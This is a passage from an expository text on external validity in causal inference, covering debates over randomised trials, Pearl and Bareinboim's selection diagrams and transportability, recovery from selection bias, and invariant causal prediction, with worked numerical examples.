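The dispute spread to economics as randomised trials became common in research on poor countries. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018) that trials deserve no special authority over other methods.

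Part of their argument concerns internal validity. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average over many hypothetical repetitions, but a researcher runs the trial once. Suppose 4 of 20 participants have a trait that strongly affects the outcome, and the researcher randomly divides them all into two groups of 10. All four will land in the same group about 9% of the time, and the estimate may then be badly wrong even though the method is unbiased. Larger trials reduce this risk, and the usual standard errors are meant to allow for it, so this is mainly an objection to treating one small trial as conclusive.

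Deaton and Cartwright's other argument, which is close to Cronbach's, is that a treatment works only in combination with what they call support factors. Free textbooks, for instance, help only pupils who can read the language the books are written in. A successful trial shows that the necessary factors were present for at least some participants, but not what those factors were. An official considering the treatment elsewhere needs to know what they were, and has to work that out from theory and local knowledge.

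In *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2010), the econometrician Guido Imbens had defended randomised trials against an earlier article by Deaton. LATE stands for local average treatment effect, the average effect on only those people whose treatment a study changed. Imbens put randomised experiments at the top of the hierarchy of evidence. He argued that researchers who can control who gets a treatment gain little by letting people choose for themselves, because this would add the problem of confounding. He agreed that results may not carry over to other places, but said this is equally true of studies without randomisation.

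Neither side believes that a government can use one trial to predict what will happen somewhere else. Imbens compares a trial with a non-randomised study of the same people, and the trial is usually better. Deaton and Cartwright ask what else a decision maker needs, which another trial in the same place would not provide.

### Disagreements about facts and about purposes

Cronbach's claim about what policy makers want is empirical, and Eleanor Chelimsky, who ran programme evaluation at the US General Accounting Office, disputed it in 1987. In 1994, Cook and Shadish judged that she had refuted it for the federal government, but they knew of no research on state or local officials and thought Cronbach might still be right about them.

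How well laboratory findings hold outside the laboratory is a factual question too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* describes a 1999 study in which Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field research on 38 topics and found a lot of agreement, with a correlation of 0.73 between effect sizes. But these topics all had enough studies to pool, which favours successful lines of research. Gregory Mitchell repeated the comparison in 2012 with 217 pairs of laboratory and field results and found large differences between fields of psychology. Results from industrial and organisational psychology held up most reliably outside the laboratory, while those from social psychology most often changed direction.

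The correlation between laboratory and field results could not settle the dispute between Mook and the critics of artificial experiments. Harlow's experiment would be just as good a test of the theory of feeding whether that correlation were perfect or zero.

Campbell and Cronbach also disagree partly about what studies are for. Campbell and Stanley saw experiments as the way to build up knowledge over many years, with later researchers retesting earlier results under new conditions. On that view it makes sense to check that each finding is correct before extending it, because a false one would mislead everyone who built on it. Cronbach had in mind an official who must decide soon, whatever the state of the evidence, and cannot wait for other researchers to find out how far a result extends.

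### Making the scheme formal

Pearl and Bareinboim complained that this literature described many threats to generalisation but seldom stated the assumptions that would justify it. Social scientists have since tried to state them. Findley, Kikuta and Denly, for example, ask whether a study's people, settings and other features are plausible choices for the population it is meant to inform, and whether its methods support conclusions about that population.

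Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman, in *Elements of External Validity* (2023), divide the problem of external validity by what changes between the experiment and the target: the people, the treatment, the outcome measure or the context. They also distinguish effect generalisation, which aims to estimate the size of the effect in the target, from sign generalisation, which aims only to establish whether that effect is positive or negative. Effect generalisation requires strong assumptions, such as that researchers have measured everything that makes the effect differ between people.

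For the second aim, Egami and Hartman suggest building several versions of the treatment, outcome or context into the study and testing each. Suppose there are four versions, and the p-values for a positive effect are 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. To test whether the effect is positive in at least r of the K versions, the researcher takes the r-th smallest p-value and multiplies it by K − r + 1:

| Claim | Calculation | Adjusted p-value |
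| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive in at least 1 of 4 | 4 × 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Positive in at least 2 of 4 | 3 × 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Positive in at least 3 of 4 | 2 × 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Positive in all 4 | 1 × 0.30 | 0.30 |

At the usual 5% level, the researcher can claim a positive effect in at least three of the four versions. This turns the old advice to choose varied cases into a statistical test. Applying the result to a fifth version still requires assuming that the four cover the kind of variation that matters.

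Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, return to the question of priority. Economists and political scientists who favour randomised and similar designs say that a causal claim is credible if it follows logically from stated assumptions and the data. Esterling and colleagues apply this standard to general claims of the form "α causes β in γ", where γ denotes the conditions the effect needs. An experiment shows only that a bundle A changed a measurement B in a setting C.

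An invented study illustrates the gap. Researchers in Riverside County, California, send reminders to people summoned for jury service. Postcards that mention fines and imprisonment raise turnout by 10% compared with ordinary reminders, and the researchers conclude that enforcement messages cause juror turnout. Random assignment supports the word "cause", but it does not show that the threat caused the increase, since the warning was also longer than the ordinary reminder. It also does not show that turnout rose, if the clerk counted valid excuses as attendance. When the researchers repeat the experiment in richer Orange County, the warning has no effect.

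Each step from A, B and C to α, β and γ therefore needs its own assumption, and Esterling and colleagues conclude that no kind of validity comes before the others. They also redefine external validity as correctly stating where an effect holds. A claim that the warning works only in poorer counties would, if true, have full external validity even if there were few such counties.

The argument shows that a general causal claim needs all of these assumptions. It is a weaker objection to Campbell's advice about the order of work, because a researcher who needs several assumptions to hold may still have good reason to secure one of them first. Stating an assumption also does not make it true. The researchers in the example decide that wealth suppresses the effect of the warning, but they have evidence from only two counties.

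The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo have suggested that enough experiments in varied enough settings would reveal how effects differ from place to place. Esterling and colleagues reply that nobody can choose suitably varied settings without some idea of which differences matter. Orange County, for example, is richer than Riverside, but it is also coastal and differs in many other ways. A county that resembled Riverside in everything except wealth would have been a better test of the researchers' explanation.

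## Using causal diagrams to decide what carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim set out the assumptions that would entitle a researcher to carry a result from one population to another, rather than adding to the existing lists of threats. They suspected that researchers preferred to cite threats because doing so looks prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites criticism. In their view, once a researcher states where two populations may differ, whether an effect carries over is a mathematical question that an algorithm can answer.

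### Marking where two populations may differ

A causal diagram represents a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of the variables with arrows into it and unmeasured background factors. The researcher does not need to know the functions.

Pearl and Bareinboim represent two populations in a single causal diagram, called a selection diagram. They assume that the same arrows apply to both populations but that the functions or background factors may differ. They add a node, labelled S, with an arrow into each variable where such a difference is possible.

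Leaving an S-node off a variable is a stronger assumption than adding one, because it means assuming that the same mechanism determines that variable in both populations, whereas an S-node only allows for a difference. In the earlier example of a trial in Los Angeles and a target population in New York, a researcher who puts an S-node only on age assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities, whatever the differences in diet or medical care. If every variable had an S-node, the trial would be useless for New York, and the researcher would have to estimate the effect from New York's own records.

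An effect is transportable if a researcher can compute its value in the target population from observational data from both populations and experiments in the source population. Any two models that fit the diagram and agree on all of these data must give the same effect in the target.

### The rules of the do-calculus

To find out whether an effect is transportable, a researcher tries to rewrite it in terms of those three kinds of data. The rules for doing so depend on which paths in the diagram are blocked. Conditioning on a set of variables blocks a path in either of two cases:

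- The path passes through a variable in the set that is not a collider on that path.
- The path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything it affects is in the set.

If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set.

Pearl published the three rules of the do-calculus in 1995. Here x, y, z and w can each stand for one variable or several.

1. A researcher can add or drop an observation z:
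P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w)
This holds if Y and Z are independent given X and W once the researcher deletes all arrows into X.

2. A researcher can treat setting z as if it were merely observing z:
P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w)
This holds if Y and Z are independent given X and W after deleting the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. The only remaining connections between Z and Y would then be through common causes, and there are none left unblocked.

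3. A researcher can add or drop an action do(z):
P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w)
This holds if Y and Z are independent given X and W after deleting the arrows into X and the arrows into those Z variables that do not affect any variable in W. (The researcher checks what affects W after deleting the arrows into X.)

For transport, the researcher writes the effect in the target as P\*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x), s\*), where s\* means that the S-nodes take the target's values. The researcher then uses the rules of do-calculus to rewrite this expression so that no term contains both do and s\*. Terms with do but not s\* can come from the source experiment, and terms with s\* but not do can come from the target's records. Estimating a term with both would require an experiment in the target, which nobody has run.

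### Three variables, three formulas

In the first case, the two cities differ only in age, z, which both studies recorded. Splitting the effect by age gives

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z, s\*) × P(z|do(x), s\*)

Rule 1 removes s\* from the first factor, because the S-node can reach the outcome only through age, and the researcher has conditioned on age. Rule 3 removes do(x) from the second, because treatment does not change anyone's age. What remains is

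P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) × P\*(z)

This is the reweighting formula from the earlier example with two age groups. Pearl and Bareinboim trace the arithmetic to demographers a century ago, who called it standardisation. Pearl and Bareinboim's derivation adds the conditions under which the formula is correct.

In the second case, neither study recorded age, but both recorded reading skill. Skill improves with age and has no effect of its own on treatment or outcome. New Yorkers read better than people in Los Angeles, and the researcher has to decide whether to reweight by skill.

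If the cities have the same age mix but New Yorkers learn to read earlier, the S-node points to skill. The path from the S-node to the outcome is then S → skill ← age → outcome. Skill is a collider on this path, which stays blocked as long as the researcher does not condition on skill. Rule 1 then gives P\*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x)), so the Los Angeles average applies unchanged to New York.

Reweighting by skill would make this estimate worse. Suppose the treatment adds 2 points for young people and 10 for old people, and half the people in each city are old, so the true average effect is 6 points in both cities.

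| | Old people who read well | Young people who read well | Everyone who reads well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| New York | 80% | 60% | 70% |

In Los Angeles, good readers are mostly old and gain 8.4 points on average, while poor readers gain 3.6. Reweighting these effects to New York's skill levels gives 0.7 × 8.4 + 0.3 × 3.6 = 6.96, which is almost a point too high.

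But the 70% could also arise if people of each age read equally well in both cities and New York's population is older. Five sixths of New Yorkers would then have to be old, and the true effect there would be 8.67, so both the unadjusted 6 and the reweighted 6.96 would be too low. The data on reading skill fit both explanations, so the researcher has to know something about the cities' schools or age mix to choose between them.

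The variable in the third case lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome. Suppose a trial shows that a drug lowers cholesterol and that cholesterol predicts heart disease. Manufacturers respond by selling other products that lower cholesterol, so people who take the drug now have different cholesterol levels from those in the trial. The S-node therefore points at cholesterol, z. Unmeasured factors may affect both who takes the drug and who gets heart disease, but the researcher assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both cholesterol and either drug use or heart disease.

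The derivation starts as in the first case, and Rule 1 again removes s\* from the first factor. The drug does change cholesterol, so Rule 3 no longer applies to the second factor, but Rule 2 lets the researcher replace do(x) with x:

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) × P\*(z|x)

Suppose that, among people given the drug in the trial, 5% of those with low cholesterol and 20% of those with high cholesterol had heart attacks. If 60% had low cholesterol, the overall rate was 11%. If 90% of people who take the drug today have low cholesterol, the formula predicts a rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. A researcher who used the formula for age would weight by cholesterol levels in the whole population, including people who do not take the drug. If 70% of that population had low cholesterol, the prediction would be 9.5%.

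An S-node that points only at the treatment does not stop a trial's result from carrying over. People in New York may be keener to take a drug than people in Los Angeles, but randomisation keeps such preferences from affecting who gets it in the trial.

### Proving that no formula exists

Suppose an S-node points at the outcome, and something unmeasured affects both treatment and outcome. Then no formula can derive the effect in the target population from the trial result and the target's records. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, identify this as the smallest diagram for which no such formula exists. If there were no unmeasured cause, the researcher could estimate the effect from the target's records, and if there were no S-node, the trial result would carry over directly.

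Their proof constructs two models that fit the diagram and match on all the data a researcher could have, but give different effects in the target. In both models, X copies an unseen coin U, as in the earlier example of an effect that is not identified. In the source population, Y is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they match. In the target, the first model reverses that rule, while the second always sets Y to 1.

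| Share of cases with Y = 1 | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source, observation | 0% | 0% |
| Source, experiment on X | 50% | 50% |
| Target, observation | 100% | 100% |
| Target, experiment on X | 50% | 100% |

The first three rows are the researcher's data, and they are the same in both models. A formula would have to give both 50% and 100% from the same data, so no such formula exists. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the researcher knows these rows exactly.

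### What the algorithm guarantees

The do-calculus does not include a procedure for choosing which rule to apply next, so a researcher who fails to find a formula cannot tell whether one exists. Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm determines whether it does.

The algorithm splits the effect into factors, each for a group of variables that share unmeasured causes. It checks whether each factor can be taken unchanged from the source experiments, and whether it can be computed from the target's observational data alone. If every factor passes at least one check, the algorithm combines them into a formula. If a factor fails both, the algorithm returns the part of the diagram that causes the failure, which Bareinboim and Pearl call an s-hedge. An s-hedge generalises the small diagram above, in which unmeasured causes tie the treatment to variables that lead to the outcome, and an S-node points into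 the group.

Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the algorithm is sound (any formula it returns is correct if the diagram is) and complete (if it returns no formula, none exists). When it returns no formula, anyone who reports a single number for the target must be relying on an assumption that is not in the diagram. Bareinboim and Pearl first presented a complete condition in 2012, and it replaced an earlier procedure that missed some transportable effects.

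The formulas can also save researchers money. For one diagram with two S-nodes, Pearl and Bareinboim derive

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) × P\*(z|w) × P(w|do(x), t) × P\*(t), summing over z, w and t

Researchers need to estimate from the trial how the outcome depends on z and how w depends on t. They need only P\*(z|w) and P\*(t) from the target's records. The diagram contains two other variables, which they don't need to measure in either place.

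Completeness is relative to the assumed diagram, so it does not protect against a wrong one. It also concerns populations and does not account for sampling error, so a correct formula can still give a very imprecise estimate from a small trial.

### Combining several studies

Two experiments can together determine an effect that neither could determine alone. In an example from Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, a drug affects survival only through a biomarker. One city resembles the target in how the drug changes the biomarker but perhaps not in how the biomarker affects survival. For a second city it is the other way round. Unmeasured causes prevent the researcher from filling either gap with the target's records. The solution takes one link from each city:

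P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P₁(z|do(x)) × P₂(y|do(z)), summing over z

Suppose that in the first city the drug brings the biomarker to a normal level in 70% of people, compared with 40% without the drug. In the second city, researchers set the biomarker directly, and 90% of people survive with a normal level and 60% with an abnormal one. In the target, survival would be 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81% with the drug and 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72% without it. Averaging the drug's effect on survival in the two cities could give the wrong answer for the target, because each city has one link that may differ there.

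Bareinboim and Pearl again give a complete algorithm, for any number of source populations.

### Recovering from a biased sample

The same approach works when the problem is how cases entered the data. Here S is again the selection indicator, and everything that affects selection has an arrow into it. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) show that a researcher can recover P(y|x) for the whole population from the selected cases alone if and only if X blocks every path between Y and S.

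The "if" part is ignorability expressed as a condition on a diagram, but the "only if" part is new. For every diagram that fails the test, the proof of the "only if" part constructs two populations that produce the same selected data but differ in P(y|x). The survey of a training course is an example, since true employment rates of 50% and 75% could produce the same replies.

Some quantities stay the same even when selection depends on the outcome. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 20 of 1,000 unexposed people. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of illness in the two groups, is (100/900) / (20/980) = 5.4. A case-control study might include everyone who is ill but only a tenth of those who are well. The risk among exposed people would then appear to be 100/190, or 53%, when it is really 10%, but the odds ratio would still be (100/90) / (20/98) =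 5.4.

Outside data can help with the rest. If a set of variables c, together with x, blocks every path between Y and S, and the researcher knows how common each c is in the whole population for each x, then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, c, S=1) × P(c|x)

The first factor comes from the biased sample and the second from a source such as a census.

To estimate a causal effect, the researcher needs covariates that deal with both confounding and selection. Two covariates may remove confounding equally well even though only one of them also separates selection from the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues show a diagram in which adjusting for the wrong one would remove the confounding but leave the selection bias.

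For diagrams without unmeasured common causes, Bareinboim and Tian (2015) show in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* that a treatment's effect can be recovered from the selected sample alone if and only if selection does not depend, directly or indirectly, on the outcome or on anything that affects the outcome other than through the treatment. For diagrams with unmeasured common causes, any formula their algorithm returns is correct, but one may exist even when the algorithm fails to find it.

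Bareinboim and Pearl later brought these problems together under the name data fusion, in an article Pearl announced in his blog post *External Validity and Extrapolations*. A researcher may have a trial from one city, hospital records from another and a survey that only some people answered. The datasets differ in their populations, in how cases were selected and in whether treatments were assigned or only observed. The task is to find out whether the datasets together determine the effect of interest.

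### The route through potential outcomes

Statisticians and epidemiologists reached the first of the three transport formulas without diagrams. In 2010 Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart reweighted a 1996 trial of an HIV treatment, with 1,156 participants, to match Americans infected with HIV in 2006. The estimated benefit shrank by about 12%. Their approach rests on two assumptions:

- Among people with the same measured characteristics z, taking part in the trial is unrelated to the potential outcomes Y₁ and Y₀.
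- Every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the trial. This is the overlap condition.

If both hold, there are three main ways to estimate the effect in the target:

- Modelling the outcome. The analyst uses the trial to predict outcomes from treatment and z, then averages the predictions over the target population.
- Weighting. The analyst weights each participant by how common people like them are in the target relative to the trial. In the example with two age groups, each young participant gets a weight of 30/80 and each old one 70/20, which again gives an average effect of 7.6 points.
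- Combining the two. The analyst starts with the average prediction for the target and adds a weighted average of the model's errors in the trial. In large samples this gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the weights are correct. Issa Dahabreh and colleagues developed estimators of this kind.

Trials often violate the overlap condition by excluding the old and the very sick. Suppose people over 75 make up 20% of the target population but were not allowed into the trial, and 60% of everyone else would recover with treatment. Recovery in the whole target population could then be anywhere from 48% to 68%. Weighting makes the gap visible, because the trial has no one over 75 to weight. An outcome model will still produce a prediction for people over 75, by extrapolating from younger ones. Stuart and colleagues proposed estimating each person's probability of being in the trial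 and comparing the distribution of these probabilities in the trial and the target population, which reveals such gaps before anyone analyses outcomes.

Diagrams do not remove the need for overlap. The transport formula uses the trial's result at every age found in the target, so it fails if the trial has no participants of one of those ages.

The two approaches mostly address different problems. Potential-outcome researchers have worked out how to estimate the effect and its margin of error, which the algorithms do not cover. But their first assumption is hard to judge without some causal account of the variables. In the reading-skill example, the assumption is true with no adjustment but becomes false if the researcher adjusts for skill. The diagram shows why. Researchers can also use it to derive formulas like the one for cholesterol, where the variable changes after treatment and the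 standard assumption does not apply.

### Where does the diagram come from?

The most obvious objection is that researchers rarely know enough to draw the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, because the researcher must defend every missing S-node as well as every missing arrow. They reply that anyone who generalises a result relies on such knowledge, whether or not they write it down, and that a diagram lets others see and dispute it.

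Researchers can check some of these assumptions. In the example where the cities differ only in age, the diagram implies that people of the same age who received the same treatment have the same distribution of outcomes in both cities' ordinary records. If the distributions differ, the diagram is wrong, but it may still be wrong if they match, because two differences between the cities could cancel out in the records but not in an experiment.

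A harder problem is that a careful researcher might put an S-node on almost every variable. Two cities differ in many ways, and few people would be confident that none of these differences changes how patients respond to a drug. The algorithm would then usually show that no formula exists. That is a useful warning, but it gives no estimate to an official who still has to decide.

The statistician Andrew Gelman works on these problems and has argued with Pearl and Bareinboim for years. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie wrote that researchers could now establish validity in situations that "would have appeared hopeless before". Gelman (2019), in *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*, replied that these situations had not looked hopeless to statisticians who knew about interactions, poststratification and multilevel models. Poststratification estimates a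 quantity within each group and reweights the groups to match the population, as in the formula for age.

Gelman is right about that formula, and Pearl and Bareinboim themselves call its arithmetic old. The criticism applies less to the rest of the theory, because poststratification gives a researcher no reason not to adjust for reading skill, and no earlier method could prove that a formula does not exist.

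Gelman treats similarity between populations as a matter of degree. In *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models*, an exchange with Bareinboim, Gelman (2012) maintains that results from one population can inform an estimate for another whenever the two have some connection. A multilevel model does this by partial pooling, which averages local evidence with evidence from elsewhere. Suppose a treatment adds 5 points on average across many places, and a small study in a new place finds 9, with a standard error of 2. If true effects vary between places with a standard deviation of 2, the two figures get equal weight and the estimate is 7. If the standard deviation is 1, the local study gets a fifth of the weight and the estimate is 5.8.

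Bareinboim objected that if the data do not determine an effect, such a model's answer depends on the analyst's prior beliefs, however large the sample. He asked for a demonstration on a toy problem, such as the one with reading skill, and Gelman answered that live applications were more convincing. Gelman also holds that "everything is connected to everything else" in the problems he studies, which would leave few missing arrows for an algorithm to use.

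Bareinboim's objection matters most when there are only two populations, one in the trial and one the target, because the analyst then has to assume how much effects vary. With results from fifty places, the analyst can estimate that variation from the data and use it in partial pooling. Even with two populations, assuming a modest amount of variation may be more believable than assuming none, as leaving out an S-node does.

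### Pearl's replies

In *More on Gelman's views of causal inference*, Pearl (2019) argues that poststratification is valid only after the researcher has decided which groups to use, and that this decision requires a causal structure. Gelman agreed that causal conclusions need causal assumptions and thought the rest was mostly terminology. Pearl disagreed. He treats stating assumptions, working out what they imply, and estimating the result as separate steps. In his view, researchers who simply assume ignorability skip the second step, so they cannot answer questions that need a different formula. Gelman denied ever claiming that identification was unnecessary.

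Pearl had a friendlier disagreement with Deaton and Cartwright, who had argued that randomised trials deserve no special authority. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, welcomed that position but was puzzled by how they described the alternatives. Selection diagrams could express much of their argument. A support factor, such as the ability to read a textbook's language, would be a variable with an arrow into the outcome, and it would get an S-node if it might be more common in one place than another.

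Some critics point to knowledge that a diagram cannot express. In a hypothetical trial of Russian roulette, one player in six dies at once. In a city where 1% of people would have died that year without playing, 17.5% of the players die. A second city has different diseases and a normal death rate of 10%, so the S-node has to point at death, and the diagram alone gives no way to use the trial. Yet anyone who knows how a revolver works can calculate that 1/6 + 5/6 × 10% = 25% of players would die there. The calculation relies on the bullet acting independently of other causes of death, which is a fact about the form of the equation that the diagram's arrows do not show.

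A reply on Pearl's blog accepts that such cases depend on constraining the outcome's equation, and says that selection diagrams remain indispensable once the researcher adds those constraints. Pearl and Bareinboim had already described their results as a worst-case analysis, because the results allow for every variable to change the treatment's effect. So "no formula exists" means that none exists without further assumptions, which are available in many sciences.

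### Asking how far an effect can shift

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) starts from two situations where the algorithm does not help. Either no formula exists, or one exists but can't be evaluated because nobody has data from the target.

Felekis and colleagues borrow from causal abstraction, the theory of how a detailed model relates to a coarser one. Transport is a special case in which the two models have the same variables and level of detail, and differ only in certain mechanisms. They look for a single map that turns the source model into the target model, rather than considering one effect at a time. If an exact map exists, every effect carries over. This requirement is stricter than ordinary transportability, because several effects may each be transportable even when no single map accounts for all of them.

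If no exact map exists, their method finds the map with the smallest worst-case error over all targets within a chosen distance of the source, then converts that error into a range for the effect. Partial transportability also produces ranges, but from a diagram that marks only which mechanisms may differ. In the map-based method, the analyst also limits how much they differ, and can narrow the range by stating the expected direction of the change.

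Felekis and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and one real ecological dataset. The ranges contained the true effect when the chosen distance was large enough to cover the actual shift. An analyst with no data from the target cannot measure that shift, and choosing too small a distance can give a narrow range that misses the true effect. The practical algorithm assumes linear relationships with additive noise.

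## Learning from what stays the same across settings

Drawing a selection diagram requires knowledge that researchers often lack. An analyst with data from several hospitals, countries or years can instead look for relations that are the same in all of them and rely only on those in a new setting. The analyst then needs no diagram, but has to assume that relations that held in every setting so far will also hold in the new one.

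### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

The idea comes from economics. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo called a relation autonomous if it still holds when other parts of the system change. His example of a relation with little autonomy was the link between a car's throttle and its top speed on a flat, dry road. A driver can measure this relation precisely and use it, but it stops holding as soon as something in the engine changes.

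Robert Lucas applied similar reasoning to economic policy in 1976. Past data may show low unemployment whenever inflation is high. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, firms and workers will come to expect the inflation, and the pattern may disappear. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, predicts that the field will have to relearn this lesson. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) accepts that the problem exists but argues that Lucas overstated it by treating it as unsolvable in principle.

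*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) credits Haavelmo with the idea. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) and *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) also cite him. *Invariant Risk Minimization* does not cite Lucas, but *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) does, and treats his critique as a limit on the whole approach. People can adapt to a policy, so a relation is invariant only with respect to some set of changes.

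### Predicting effects and predicting causes

A single batch of data does not show whether P(y|x) or P(x|y) will stay the same in the next. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) suggests that the direction of cause and effect can help. It assumes that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how common each value of the cause is, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other.

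| | Causal prediction | Anticausal prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | The input causes the outcome | The outcome causes the input |
| Example | Predicting lung cancer from smoking | Predicting whether a message is spam from its words |
| Factor expected to stay the same | P(y\|x) | P(x\|y) |
| If the cause becomes more or less common | Covariate shift, so P(y\|x) still holds | P(y\|x) changes, and the analyst recomputes it with Bayes' rule |
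| Extra inputs without outcomes | No help in learning P(y\|x) | May help |

The last row concerns semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled cases can be used to estimate P(x). In the causal direction, P(x) contains no information about P(y|x), so unlabelled cases should not help. In the anticausal direction, they can help because P(x) and P(y|x) both depend on how y produces x. For instance, if messages fall into two clusters by wording, the clusters are probably spam and ordinary mail. Schölkopf and colleagues found that results from three earlier studies fitted this prediction. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar findings for language processing.

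In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalls that the group began by thinking about covariate shift and then noticed that many classifiers seemed to solve anticausal problems. Recognising handwritten digits is one such problem, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

Arjovsky and colleagues disagree about this example. They regard most image classification as causal, with a fairly stable P(y|x), because the label in a dataset is usually assigned by a person who has looked at the image. They consider predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray different, because that label does not come from the input. Which side is right affects where one should expect ordinary training to fail. Neither argument helps an analyst who doesn't know the causal direction, or whose variables share a hidden common cause, which Schölkopf and colleagues assume is absent. The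 independence assumption is also doubtful for the people in Lucas's critique, whose responses change with the policy.

### One stable regression

Most datasets contain both causes and effects of the outcome. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example:

X₁ = noise with variance v

Y = X₁ + noise with variance v

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

So X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The settings differ only in v. An analyst who wants to predict Y can run three regressions:

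| Inputs | Coefficient on X₁ | Coefficient on X₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ only | 1 | |
| X₂ only | | v/(v + ½) |
| Both | 1/(v + 1) | v/(v + 1) |

The coefficients in the last row come from weighting two noisy estimates of Y by their precision. X₁ differs from Y by an error with variance v, and X₂ differs from Y by an error with variance 1, so the weights are in the ratio 1/v to 1. The coefficients on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 when v is 10, and 0.91 and 0.09 when v is 0.1. Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient in every setting.

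Suppose the analyst has equal amounts of data from settings with v = 10 and v = 20. Pooling them gives the coefficients for v = 15, which are 0.0625 and 0.9375. This table compares the average squared errors:

| Setting | Pooled regression on both | Regression on X₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, v = 10 | 0.92 | 10 |
| Training, v = 20 | 0.96 | 20 |
| New, v = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.1 |
| New, v = 10, but the noise in X₂ has variance 100 | 87.9 | 10 |

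The stable regression predicts far worse than the pooled regression in the settings that resemble the training data, but better in the two new ones. An intervention that held X₂ at a million would make the pooled regression's error enormous and leave the stable regression's error unchanged. Which regression is the better choice therefore depends on how different the new settings will be.

Importance weights do not solve this problem, because P(y|x₁, x₂) changes with v. Training for the worst case among the training settings does not solve it either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to training on a weighted average of those settings, which still gives X₂ a large coefficient.

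### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned the search for stable regressions into an algorithm that looks for the direct causes of an outcome Y. They assume that some set of inputs S\* predicts Y through the same linear equation in every setting, with errors that have the same distribution everywhere and are unrelated to the inputs in S\*. The direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption if nothing intervenes on Y itself and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. The inputs may change in any way between settings, and the analyst does not need to know what changed them.

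The algorithm has three steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, fit a regression of Y on that subset using the pooled data.
2. Test whether the residuals (the outcomes minus the predictions) have the same mean and variance in every setting. Reject the subset if they do not. A slower version fits separate regressions and compares them with the Chow test, which economists have used since 1960 to detect changed coefficients.
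3. Keep only the inputs that appear in every subset that survived.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what determines crop yields and has data from several regions. If {rain, fertiliser} and {rain, soil type} are the only subsets the algorithm does not reject, it reports rain alone. Either fertiliser or soil type might also be a cause, but the data do not show which.

The intersection step leads to a guarantee. With tests at the 5% level,

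P(reported inputs are all in S\*) ≥ 95%

The test wrongly rejects the true set S\* at most 5% of the time. When the test does not reject S\*, S\* is one of the sets the algorithm intersects, so every input it reports belongs to S\*. The researcher can test thousands of subsets without correcting for the number of tests, because a false report can occur only when the test rejects S\*.

The guarantee does not rule out missed causes. With a single setting, the empty set passes the test, so the algorithm reports no causes. More varied settings eliminate more subsets. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normal errors, the algorithm can identify every direct cause if there is a separate experiment on each input. For some diagrams, one experiment on a well-chosen cause is enough.

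Analysts who divide their own data into settings can lose the guarantee if they split by Y or by anything Y affects. They may split by something that comes before Y, such as year of birth in a study of wages. An instrument can also define the settings. Peters and colleagues show that a modified test then keeps the guarantee even when hidden variables affect both the inputs and Y, as long as the exclusion restriction holds.

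The number of subsets to test is a practical limit, because 20 inputs have more than a million. The method also requires errors to have the same distribution in every setting, which is a strict condition. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the noise in Y has variance 10 in one setting and 20 in the other, so with enough data the algorithm would reject every subset, including the correct one.

### From finding causes to predicting in new settings

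Peters and colleagues' cautious method suits a search for causes but makes for poor predictions. If all the settings are identical, their algorithm reports no causes, so a forecaster who used only the reported causes would have no inputs. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) keep the test but do not intersect the subsets that pass it. Instead, they choose the passing subset that predicts best on held-back data, even if it includes inputs that are not causes.

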